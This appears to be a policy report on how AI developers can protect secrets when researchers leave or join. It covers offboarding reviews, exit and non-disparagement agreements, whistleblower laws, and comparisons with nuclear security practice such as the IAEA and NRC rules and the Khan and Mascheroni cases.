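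The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017), written for US agencies that handle classified information, recommends being as open with staff about monitoring as operations allow. It also recommends involving lawyers, privacy officials and whistleblower protection officials in designing the programme. An AI developer would benefit from doing the same. If an employee criticises the company's safety record and then resigns, reviewing her messages could look like retaliation even if the company reviews everyone's.

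Applying the same rules to everyone is the best protection against that suspicion. The employer can review all leavers with a given level of access, whatever their reasons for going, and record why it looks further at a particular person. The reviewer should look for innocent explanations as actively as for signs of theft. In Europe, data protection law may let former employees demand that the employer erase personal data it no longer needs, so the employer needs a rule for how long it keeps the review's results.

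### Hiring from a rival

Fast-growing AI developers hire more people than they lose, so their hiring rules apply to more people than their offboarding rules do. Unlike the old employer, the new one can also see what Hanna does next.

The rules should start at the interview. A Mondaq commentary on Apple's lawsuit recommends training hiring managers to tell candidates explicitly not to disclose or bring anything that belongs to another employer. Interviewers can still ask about published work, general problems and how a candidate would approach a new task. If Hanna starts to describe an unpublished method, the interviewer should stop her and make a note of it. Merely hearing a secret may not make the company liable, as Judge Rita Lin held in xAI's case, but using it later could.

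Once Hanna accepts the job, Counihan and colleagues recommend having her certify that she doesn't have a former employer's trade secrets or confidential information. No experienced researcher could honestly sign that if it's read literally, because she remembers plenty of confidential information. Hanna could more honestly certify that she has kept no files, devices or working accounts, and that she won't use or disclose secrets she remembers. If she finds an old file, she should tell the legal department without opening it or sending it to anyone at the new company.

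Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend background checks at their third security level for people in sensitive jobs, to identify possible insider threats to the new employer. But a check of Hanna's history does not show whether she will bring an old employer's methods with her.

The strongest control a hiring company has is to keep a new employee off overlapping work for a while. If she designed training methods for reasoning models at her old company, the new one could assign her to another problem for three or six months. During that time, her most time-sensitive knowledge loses value, and her new colleagues can record and date their own work in case they later need to prove they made a discovery independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a similar cooling-off period at their fifth level, for staff who move between highly protected projects within the same company.

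But the rival probably hired Hanna for exactly the work she would have to avoid. A company in a race may be unwilling to pay millions for a researcher and then leave her main skill unused. Separation is therefore most realistic when it covers one project instead of a whole field, and when someone outside the research team decides when it ends. A manager whose project would benefit from Hanna's knowledge shouldn't make that decision alone.

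### What AI developers have published

AI developers have published very little about how they handle departures. Some of their safety frameworks describe how they protect model weights, but none of the large developers appears to have released an offboarding checklist, a deadline for closing accounts, or figures on how many leavers it reviews and what those reviews find. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower security levels, which include structured offboarding.

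Lawsuits have revealed more about offboarding than the companies have volunteered, including xAI's log reviews and exit certificates and Google's questioning of Ding. On the hiring side, Apple and OpenAI have answered each other's accusations by pointing to policies or instructions against using other companies' information, but neither has shown how it enforces them.

Developers could publish simple results of their offboarding without revealing what their detection software looks for. A company could report how long it usually takes to close a leaver's accounts, what share of leavers had a completed log review before their last day, and how often later audits found access that should have ended. Developers have a fair reason to keep the detection methods themselves secret, since publishing them could help a thief.

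## Which exit agreements stop former staff from speaking about safety?

The exit agreements most likely to silence former staff contain a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company even when the criticism is true and reveals no secrets. A confidentiality clause can have a similar effect if it covers almost everything that happens at work. Some laws override these contracts when a former employee reports wrongdoing to the authorities, but people who speak to the public have much less protection.

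### What each term forbids

Suppose Hanna, now at a rival, wants to publish one sentence about her old employer: "The company cut the safety tests on its latest model from six weeks to one."

A confidentiality clause forbids former employees to reveal information that the company keeps private. It may cover the company's schedule for testing its models even if the schedule isn't a trade secret, though a California court may refuse to enforce a very broad clause. The clause applies even if revealing the schedule would make the company look good. Former employees can usually repeat the schedule if a newspaper has already published it. They can also say that they think the company tests its models too little, as long as they give no private details.

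A non-disparagement clause forbids former employees from saying things that make the company look bad, such as that it tests too little. Unless the contract makes an exception, the clause applies even to statements that are true or have already been widely read in a newspaper.

A leaver who signs a release of claims gives up the right to sue the employer over past events. Hanna could sign one and still publish her sentence, but if the company had dismissed her for objecting to the shorter tests, she could no longer sue over the dismissal. Employers often put all these terms in one document and offer severance pay for signing it, so a leaver who needs the money has to accept them all.

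### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. The news site Vox revealed these terms on 17 May 2024, in a report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024).

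The agreement stayed out of the news partly because people who had signed it couldn't mention it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employees Want Protections to Speak Out on ‘Serious Risks’ of AI* (2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit earlier that year, risked his equity by refusing to sign.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after Vox's report. In a post quoted by Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

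Vox then published documents that made these explanations harder to accept. Kwon had signed a letter telling departing staff with vested units, OpenAI's form of equity, that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them, as Hasnain quotes it. The release came with the ban on criticism, so someone who followed a letter that mentioned only legal claims could lose the right to speak. In two cases Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. Altman had signed company documents from April 2023 that allowed OpenAI to take back equity, which proves that he approved them but not that he had read the clause.

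On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled, and would not cancel, any vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In a statement reported by Quartz, it also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the leaver. Bloomberg described those released as a majority of former staff, so some may have remained bound.

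Former staff still had to keep OpenAI's information confidential. InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reports that Jacob Hilton, a former employee, welcomed the change but wrote that people could still fear "being fired and sued for damages". He added that OpenAI's contracts for new staff had historically allowed it to take vested equity from anyone it fired for breaching confidentiality.

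The dispute resurfaced in April 2025, when 12 former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's change from a non-profit. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, said in a declaration that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the exit practices. This is an allegation, not a court finding, and Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor.

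### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

Two years after OpenAI's reversal, some British staff at Google DeepMind found that their contracts barred them for life from criticising Google. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, drew attention to the clause on 21 October 2026, when she told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's military work. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just left, published the wording from an agreement he signed in 2024. He had formally complained about it in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

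On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause banning criticism after employment. Google has also removed the clause from contracts for new recruits, but it hasn't said whether it will change existing contracts. Current employees want the clause deleted from theirs, because an internal promise gives them less legal certainty than a new contract.

British law voids any part of the clause that would stop a protected disclosure, such as a public-interest report about a crime or a danger to health and safety. But a researcher can't easily tell whether her warning would qualify, and she may keep quiet rather than find out in court. One employee told the Washington Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was basically to intimidate people. Liguori spoke anyway, and her interview prompted colleagues to check their contracts.

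### Which laws protect former staff

Most of the protections relevant to AI developers cover former staff, but only if they report certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain people.

| Law | Does it cover former staff? | What does it protect? | Does it protect public statements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act, section 1833(b) | Yes | Confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking to a government official or a lawyer, and sealed court filings | No |
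| Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Yes | Reports to the SEC about possible breaches of securities law | No |
| California's SB 53 | Not expressly | Reports by certain safety staff to the authorities or responsible people in the company | No |
| California Government Code, section 12964.5 | Yes, if they sign an exit agreement | Information about unlawful acts in the workplace | Yes |
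| European Union whistleblower directive | Yes | Reports about breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Under certain conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Yes | Reports of lawbreaking or substantial danger to the government or within the company | No |

Under section 1833(b), Hanna can reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence if her only purpose is to report or help investigate a suspected violation of law. The section gives her immunity under trade secret law but doesn't mention claims for breach of contract. An employer whose confidentiality agreements omit notice of this immunity can't recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the federal act. The section would not protect Hanna if she gave the secret to a newspaper, or if shortening the safety tests was dangerous but legal.

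The SEC's rule bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation. Hanna's sentence might describe such a violation if her old employer had told investors that it tested every model for six weeks. The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers asked the SEC in July 2024 to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had broken the rule.

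SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to covering safety itself. It bars developers of the most advanced models from making or enforcing contracts that stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Hanna worked on training methods, so she probably wouldn't have qualified even before she left. A safety tester who signs an exit agreement before her last day has a better claim to protection, because she is still an employee when the company makes the contract.

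California bans exit terms that stop employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, so former staff can speak publicly about those acts. Legislators wrote the ban mainly to address harassment and discrimination, but it also covers other conduct that an employee reasonably believes is unlawful. It is uncertain whether a breach of an AI safety law counts as an act "in the workplace".

The EU's whistleblower directive expressly covers people whose jobs have ended, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. A former employee can go public if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they haven't acted properly within the time allowed, usually three months. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent danger. The directive can also protect her if she has to reveal a trade secret to expose the breach. It would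 probably be little help to a San Francisco engineer whose former employer sued her in California, and it doesn't cover dangers that involve no breach of EU law.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill part of that gap in the United States if it became law. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who act in good faith, and they would not have to prove that anyone broke the law, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. It would protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also forbid contracts that waive these rights, and its remedies would include double back pay. Senators from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. In June 2026 it was still in the Senate's health, education and labour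 committee, with no recorded progress, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

### Speaking without revealing secrets

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached a huge audience without revealing any obvious technical secret. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. He therefore no longer had a financial interest in Anthropic's success, though he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, publicly agreed with Coxon's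 warning.

On 5 October, Coxon testified at a New York City Council hearing that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, also testified. The council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for violations, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

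The council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited other current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). The choice could affect their legal protection. Section 1833(b) would probably protect Hanna if she told a council official a trade secret in confidence to report suspected lawbreaking, but it would not protect her if she revealed the secret at the public hearing.

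General warnings like Coxon's are unlikely to expose a secret, but they are hard to check. The council can't test his estimate that humanity will lose control, whereas it could ask a company for records of how long the company tested a model. A confidentiality clause is most likely to cover the details that make a warning easier to verify.

### When the danger involves a secret design

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 shows how hard it can be to warn about a risk without revealing a secret. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang were worried about new model designs that might make an AI system's reasoning harder for people to read. Those designs are also among OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets, and even a general warning about them could give a rival a useful hint.

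After a news site reported on a technique in OpenAI's latest model, OpenAI investigated and asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, investigators suspected them of leaking to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Some of their messages to him had been set to disappear. Balesni, one of the three, says that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. All three researchers deny disclosing confidential information to outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the news site.

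OpenAI says it dismissed the employees for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, and that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their public letter. It denies that their safety concerns were the reason. The company hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge which account is right. It may have good reason not to, since publishing the evidence could reveal the same sensitive information.

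Korbak says colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. If he is right, OpenAI may hear less about its own failures, including security failures. Wang says that she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access to an executive's email and that nobody did. Departing employees who expect the company to treat them as suspects have little reason to mention problems like this.

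### An agreement that leaves room for warnings

A developer can protect its technical secrets by listing what must stay private, such as model weights, code, unpublished designs and training methods, and unfixed security weaknesses. The agreement can also say that leavers are free to criticise the company's approach to safety, discuss whether it kept its public promises, and reveal the agreement's terms. Hanna could then publish her sentence about the shorter tests, but not the training method that made the model so capable or instructions for getting past its safeguards.

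Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed a similar balance in a public letter in June 2024. They asked companies to allow open criticism that didn't reveal trade secrets, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators. Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that companies would also promise not to retaliate against people who went public after those channels had failed. Trying those channels first gives the company a chance to fix a problem before its competitors hear about it, but a slow internal process could delay an urgent warning.

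The agreement should not affect vested shares, because losing them would punish a leaver far more than most breaches could justify. If the company wants a release of claims, it can offer extra severance pay in return, without banning criticism. It could also let leavers send a draft statement to a lawyer who can mark technical secrets but cannot object to the criticism. Some leavers won't trust a lawyer the company pays, so the agreement should say that they can contact a regulator without asking anyone first.

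If a model's design is dangerous, a former employee may be unable to explain the problem publicly without revealing confidential details of the design. An outside assessor who has promised confidentiality could examine the design instead. Anthropic has agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access much like an employee's. But it told its staff not to share some kinds of information with them, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. Someone who left Anthropic with concerns about an architecture would therefore need to take them to a board member or an official who was allowed to see it.

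## How does nuclear security treat people who leave?

Under the rules for guarding nuclear sites, people mostly stop counting as insiders once they leave, but American law on nuclear weapons secrets binds them for life. Physical security at these sites protects material, which stays behind when an engineer resigns, while much of what an AI developer wants to protect leaves with the employee. The closest nuclear precedents for AI come from efforts to stop weapons knowledge from spreading between countries.

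### Definitions that depend on access

Many countries use guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to write their own nuclear security rules. Its main recommendations on physical protection, INFCIRC/225/Revision 5 (2011), define an insider as someone "with authorized access to nuclear facilities or nuclear material in transport" who could attempt theft or sabotage, or help an outsider do so. The workshop document *A State's Physical Protection Regime* reproduces this definition.

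A more detailed guide from 2020, the IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, extends the definition to people with authorised access to sensitive information. It classifies all other adversaries as external. An engineer who resigns from a uranium enrichment plant therefore stops being an insider on her last day, although she keeps all her knowledge. The guide also lists knowledge as one of three attributes that give insiders an advantage, so she can still have an insider's advantage after she leaves.

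Whether a former engineer counts as an insider or an external adversary matters because the IAEA guide describes different defences for each. Detecting external adversaries depends mainly on noticing when someone breaks through a barrier, and a former engineer who explains a design in another country doesn't break through any. If a friend who still works at the plant helps her, the guide treats this as collusion between an insider and an external adversary. In its single paragraph on ending someone's employment, the guide advises employers to cancel the person's access and authority, use a non-disclosure agreement, and change passwords, encryption keys and access codes.

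The IAEA is revising its 2011 recommendations. In *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, calls the 2011 text's treatment of insiders "limited". Insiders took part in nearly every nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known, so NTI wants countries to set up formal insider threat programmes. It also wants every nuclear power plant to be able to withstand at least one well-placed insider. None of its proposals on insiders mentions former staff.

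One of NTI's own examples, the 2014 sabotage of the Doel-4 nuclear plant in Belgium, involves people who had left. Someone drained the lubricant from a turbine, which shut the plant for months, and investigators never identified the saboteur. But they found that Ilyass Boughalab, who had clearance for the plant's vital areas, had left almost two years earlier to fight for Islamic State, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*. He had nothing to do with the sabotage. NTI counts two employees who left to fight for the group. Belgium responded with more surveillance and wider use of rules that require two or three people to be present for sensitive work. Those measures apply to people inside a plant and couldn't affect what Boughalab already knew about it.

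### What American plants assume attackers know

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, sets the design basis threat for American plants. The public text, in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, doesn't mention former employees. It requires plants to prepare for a violent attack by outsiders who have "sufficient knowledge to identify specific equipment or locations" and who may have active or passive help from inside. Plants must also prepare for "an internal threat", which the text doesn't define.

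A former operator could easily have given the attackers that knowledge. The plant has to be ready for the attackers wherever they got it, so the rule indirectly covers people who leave. In the 1990s the NRC already had plants prepare for three attackers and one passive insider who supplied information about the plant, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Unpublished parts of the threat description may deal with former staff more directly, since most of this analysis isn't public, according to the NRC's *Threat Assessment* page.

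An AI developer could protect its model weights in the same way, by designing defences that work even if an intruder already knows its project names, its staff and which alerts nobody checks. A leaver's knowledge of the security system would then be much less useful to a thief. This approach does little to protect algorithmic insights, because a rival can learn those directly from a leaver without breaking in.

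### How nuclear employers check staff

eCFR's *§ 73.56 Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* requires American nuclear power plants to vet people before letting them work unescorted in protected areas. The plant must check each applicant's identity, credit history, criminal record and reputation, and question their present and former employers. Applicants also take a psychological test, and a psychologist or psychiatrist interviews those whose results raise concerns or whose jobs are critical to safety or security. People who can affect a plant's safety or security by computer go through the same process, even if they work remotely.

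The checks would continue after she started. She would have to report any arrest, and she and her colleagues would train every year to notice and report worrying behaviour in one another. If a report gave the plant reason to doubt her reliability, the plant would have to suspend or end her access while it investigated.

Plants also share some information about people who have left. If one plant ended Hanna's access because of misconduct, another plant considering her could obtain that information if she had signed a release. She would have a right to see what the investigators collected and correct any mistakes. If she left on good terms and returned after more than 30 days but within a year, the NRC's *§ 26.59 Authorization reinstatement* would require a new declaration from her and a check of her recent history. These rules help a plant decide whether to let her back in, but they don't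 require anyone to monitor what she does with her knowledge in the meantime.

AI developers would have trouble copying this exchange of records. A shared list could become a blacklist of people who had annoyed a former employer, including those who had criticised its safety record. Rivals that used it to coordinate their hiring could also face antitrust claims. A list of past misconduct would also contain nothing about the most common kind of leaver, who has done nothing wrong but remembers her work.

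The US Department of Energy, which owns the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, has stricter checks for its most sensitive jobs. Its Human Reliability Program, set out in part 712 of the same federal regulations, covers people who work with nuclear weapons or large amounts of weapons-usable material. Each year they have a medical and psychological assessment and a review by their supervisor, and they also take random drug and alcohol tests. The department can remove someone from this work immediately if a concern arises. The programme certifies people for particular jobs, so it stops applying when they leave those jobs.

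The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would loosen some of the agency's requirements by replacing many detailed rules, including some on access authorisation, with broader performance goals. The NRC estimates that this would save industry and government between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that the changes could allow plant owners to weaken their defences dramatically. Vetting on this scale is expensive, even for an industry that has done it for decades.

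### Secrets that people must keep for life

People who work with classified nuclear information also need a security clearance. The NRC ends a clearance when the holder no longer needs it or has been away from the relevant job for 90 days. The employer then gives the person a final security briefing and has them sign a security termination statement. In the Department of Energy's version, departing staff confirm that they have handed over all classified material, promise not to reveal classified information, and agree to tell the FBI if anyone tries to get it from them. AI developers could usefully add a similar promise to report such attempts to their exit interviews, though they would need to name their own contact in place of the FBI.

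The termination statement reminds people of a duty they have whether or not they sign. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of information called Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept and redefined. It covers designing and making nuclear weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate energy. This information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it until the government declassifies it. One section of the 1954 act makes it a crime for anyone "being or having been" an employee or contractor to reveal Restricted Data to an unauthorised person. This law explicitly mentions former staff, unlike the definitions used to guard nuclear sites.

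Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni's case shows how long the duty of secrecy lasts. He was a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory until 1988. Twenty years later he offered to help Venezuela build nuclear weapons, and gave a 132-page document containing Restricted Data to an undercover FBI agent he believed was a Venezuelan official. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years in prison in 2015. Checks on his old accounts would have been useless two decades after he left, so the case depended on investigators learning of his interest and approaching him.

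A prosecutor in such a case doesn't have to show that the information had commercial value, and the defendant can't argue that it is part of their general skill. This is workable for weapons design because few lawful jobs outside government require the secret details. A similar law for AI could make much of Hanna's ordinary expertise a state secret and leave her unable to work in her field. It could also stay in force long after the methods it covered became obsolete.

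Permanent secrecy has failed even for nuclear weapons when outsiders could work out the secret. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had never held a security clearance and relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. AI developers' insights are probably harder to keep secret than bomb designs, because several companies are working on the same problems and publishing some of their results.

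### Why nuclear security can concentrate on material

A person who knows how to build a nuclear weapon still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which someone could make a first bomb. Sites can weigh this material, seal it in containers and compare the total with their records. The IAEA guide warns that an insider could repeatedly remove amounts too small for the instruments to detect, but even then some material would be missing. Hanna's departure doesn't change her old employer's files, so checking them would not reveal what knowledge she took with her.

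An American experiment in the 1960s supports the emphasis on guarding nuclear material. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design in about three years. If outsiders can work out a design this way, guarding the material protects against them as well as against former staff.

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium, since nobody can train a large model without them. The need for chips would be a barrier if Hanna took her knowledge to someone who couldn't get enough computing power. But a rival AI developer already has the chips, so it would face no comparable barrier to using what she knows.

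The nuclear approach also relies on its labour market. People with weapons secrets have few lawful employers, mostly governments that check their staff. In the civil industry, someone who leaves one American plant for another stays under the same regulator. The approach doesn't require people to stay in one job for decades. The NRC has a procedure for workers who return within a year, which suggests that such breaks are fairly common, but the rules give no turnover figures to compare with those for AI staff.

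NTI reports that potentially dozens of countries are interested in nuclear energy for the first time, and that established nuclear countries are developing new kinds of small reactor. Nuclear engineers may therefore have more employers to choose from, some in countries with little experience of nuclear security.

### A. Q. Khan's departure from the Netherlands

The nuclear field has faced a serious problem with a departing employee, though its rules on guarding sites might suggest otherwise. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work in 1972 at a Dutch engineering company that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo, where he helped translate secret German designs. His employer moved him to less sensitive work in October 1975 after he aroused suspicion. That December he went to Pakistan on holiday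 and resigned from there.

Khan took centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that supplied the parts. From Pakistan he wrote to former colleagues asking for technical details. One of them, Frits Veerman, had already warned the company about him and later lost his job. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information through such letters, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because the authorities hadn't served the summons properly. Pakistan was producing weapons-grade uranium within about a decade of his departure, and Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

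Khan's case shows that moving someone to other work can come too late, and that a former employee's contacts can be as useful as his memory. Khan knew which companies could make difficult parts and whom to ask when something didn't work. A researcher who has left an AI developer may likewise know which data suppliers are reliable and which old teammate can explain a failed training run.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Khan took documents, so his success doesn't show what someone could rebuild from memory alone. Pakistan had to buy equipment secretly, build factories and spend years making the centrifuges work. Hanna's new employer already has most of what it needs. It can also hire her openly, so her old employer can't treat the move itself as a sign of espionage.

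### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of its weapons scientists lost their pay and status. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills abroad, and in 1992 Russian authorities stopped dozens of missile specialists who were about to leave for North Korea.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia responded by setting up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which opened in 1994. It paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, usually at the institutes where they already worked. A similar centre opened in Ukraine, and the US Department of Energy ran its own programmes. All of these efforts were among the few security measures in any field designed specifically for people who might leave with dangerous knowledge.

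In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber tested whether such payments helped. They surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, and about a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. This result is encouraging, but the grants may have gone to people who already had stronger ties to the West, and a survey answer doesn't show what someone would do with a real job offer.

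The programmes also had trouble finding the right people. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, examined 97 Department of Energy projects and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists involved had never claimed experience with weapons of mass destruction. An AI developer that offered retention bonuses to everyone could similarly spend most of the money on people who could reveal little if they left.

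The larger difference is financial need. A modest grant could matter to a physicist who hadn't been paid for months, but AI researchers are already among the best-paid employees in the world and can lawfully move to other well-funded employers, often in the same city. The programmes for Soviet scientists also had the support of several governments that all wanted the scientists to stay where they were, whereas AI developers compete to hire the same researchers.

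### Skills that weapons designers learn by practice

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers described spending years learning, through practice and from experienced colleagues, to judge whether a new design would work. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that this skill would die out if countries stopped designing and testing weapons for long enough, and that later designers would have to relearn much of the work even though they had the documents.

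They supported this with the history of early weapons programmes. Soviet scientists had detailed information about the American plutonium bomb from spies, and Britain had scientists who had worked on the wartime project. Both countries still needed years to build their first bombs. Some of that time went on producing plutonium, so a lack of tacit knowledge can't explain the whole delay. The Livermore experiment also suggests that capable newcomers can get quite far without tacit knowledge, although they never had to build the bomb they designed.

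Weapons skills were unusually slow to relearn, which limits the comparison with AI. Nuclear tests were expensive and rare, while an AI researcher can try an idea on a small model in an afternoon. A rival AI developer could therefore make up for missing experience faster than a new weapons programme could, except for skills that come only from running the largest models.

### Controls on sharing know-how abroad

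The United States also regulates nuclear know-how that isn't classified. Part 810 of the Department of Energy's regulations requires Americans to have permission before helping with certain nuclear activities abroad. They have standing permission for some countries and technologies and must apply for others. The rule covers advice and training as well as documents, and it applies whether people act for an employer or on their own.

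Szuhsiung Ho, an American nuclear engineer who ran a consulting company, broke this rule by recruiting experts from the US nuclear industry to advise a Chinese state-owned company without authorisation. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a two-year prison sentence. The unauthorised help was itself the offence, so the government didn't have to prove that the experts had taken files or revealed a trade secret.

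The Export Administration Regulations, run by the US Commerce Department, are the nearest equivalent for AI. They restrict the transfer of listed technologies, including advanced chip designs, and telling a foreign national about one can count as an export even inside the United States. In January 2025 the department issued a rule adding the weights of the most powerful closed models to the list, but not the know-how for making them. In May 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

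| Situation | Part 810 (nuclear) | Export Administration Regulations (AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Giving spoken advice abroad | Covered for listed nuclear activities | Covered for listed technologies and some military or weapons uses |
| Telling a foreign colleague in the United States | Can require permission | Can require a licence |
| Sharing published information | Generally exempt | Generally exempt |
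| Explaining how to train a language model | Not covered | Mostly outside the list |
| Moving from one American employer to another | Not restricted in itself | Not restricted in itself |

The Commerce Department can also restrict what Americans do for certain foreign users, even when no listed technology is involved. In May 2025 it warned that people might need a licence to help train AI models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. This could apply to a former employee who took such a job, but not to Hanna, whose new employer is an ordinary American company.

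Extending the rules to training methods would create problems inside AI developers too. Many of their researchers are foreign nationals, so a developer might need a licence before an employee could explain a method to one of them. Officials would also have to define which methods the rules covered, and the list could be out of date before they finished it. A narrow rule about a few foreign military users would be easier to enforce than a general rule about AI expertise.

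### A threat description that includes leavers

An AI developer could borrow the written design basis threat from nuclear security and add former employees, whom the nuclear definitions leave out. It should state what a former employee knows, how long ago they left, whom they work for now, and which former colleagues they still talk to. Staff serving notice still have authorised access, so the existing description of insiders covers them.

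Security planners would use the description to test their defences. They might ask whether an engineer would recognise that a friendly call from Hanna had turned into a request for secret settings, or whether an outsider who knew the names of her old projects could talk his way into an account. The description should cover a type of person and should not become a reason to keep files on individuals. The three-year period below is a starting point, and a developer should adjust it to match how long its insights and security arrangements last.

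> The organisation must be able to protect itself against a person who left within the past three years and no longer has authorised access. This person can explain at least one important unpublished method and knows how nearby teams work, including some of their security weaknesses. The person's technical knowledge loses value over time, but their knowledge of the security system stays useful until the organisation changes that system. They now work for a competitor, a start-up or a foreign government that has the staff and computing power to use what they know, whether or not it asked for the information. They are still in contact with current staff, who may reveal more without realising it. They may act deliberately or by mistake, and may have a file, device or login that the organisation overlooked. Changing jobs, using general skill and raising safety concerns are not threats in themselves.

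## Is it better to slow departures or to limit what each person knows?

Limiting who knows an insight usually protects it better than delaying the people who leave, especially if the insight stays useful for years. But secrecy inside a company slows research every day, whereas garden leave costs money only when someone resigns. Garden leave also works on people who already know the secret, when it is too late to restrict their access.

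### Ways to slow a departure

Garden leave and noncompetes both let Hanna's knowledge age before a rival can use it. During garden leave she is still employed and paid, but a noncompete takes effect after her employment ends, often without pay. Retention pay, such as a bonus or slowly vesting shares, is meant to keep her from leaving.

Garden leave is fairly cheap for a large developer. Suppose 60 people know an important method, 15% of them leave each year, and each earns $800,000. Three months' leave for the nine who leave would cost $1.8 million a year. A small start-up might struggle to pay that, and the employee would lose three months of practice in a field that changes quickly. In California, where noncompetes are void, a court might object to a compulsory notice period that had the same effect. A developer there would do better to offer leave on terms that employees want to accept.

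Retention pay has to beat whatever a rival offers, and its effect weakens once the money is paid or the shares vest. Google's costly deal to bring back Noam Shazeer kept him for only two years, though he might have left sooner if it had paid him less. A company can more easily afford large retention payments if eight researchers know the secret than if 60 do.

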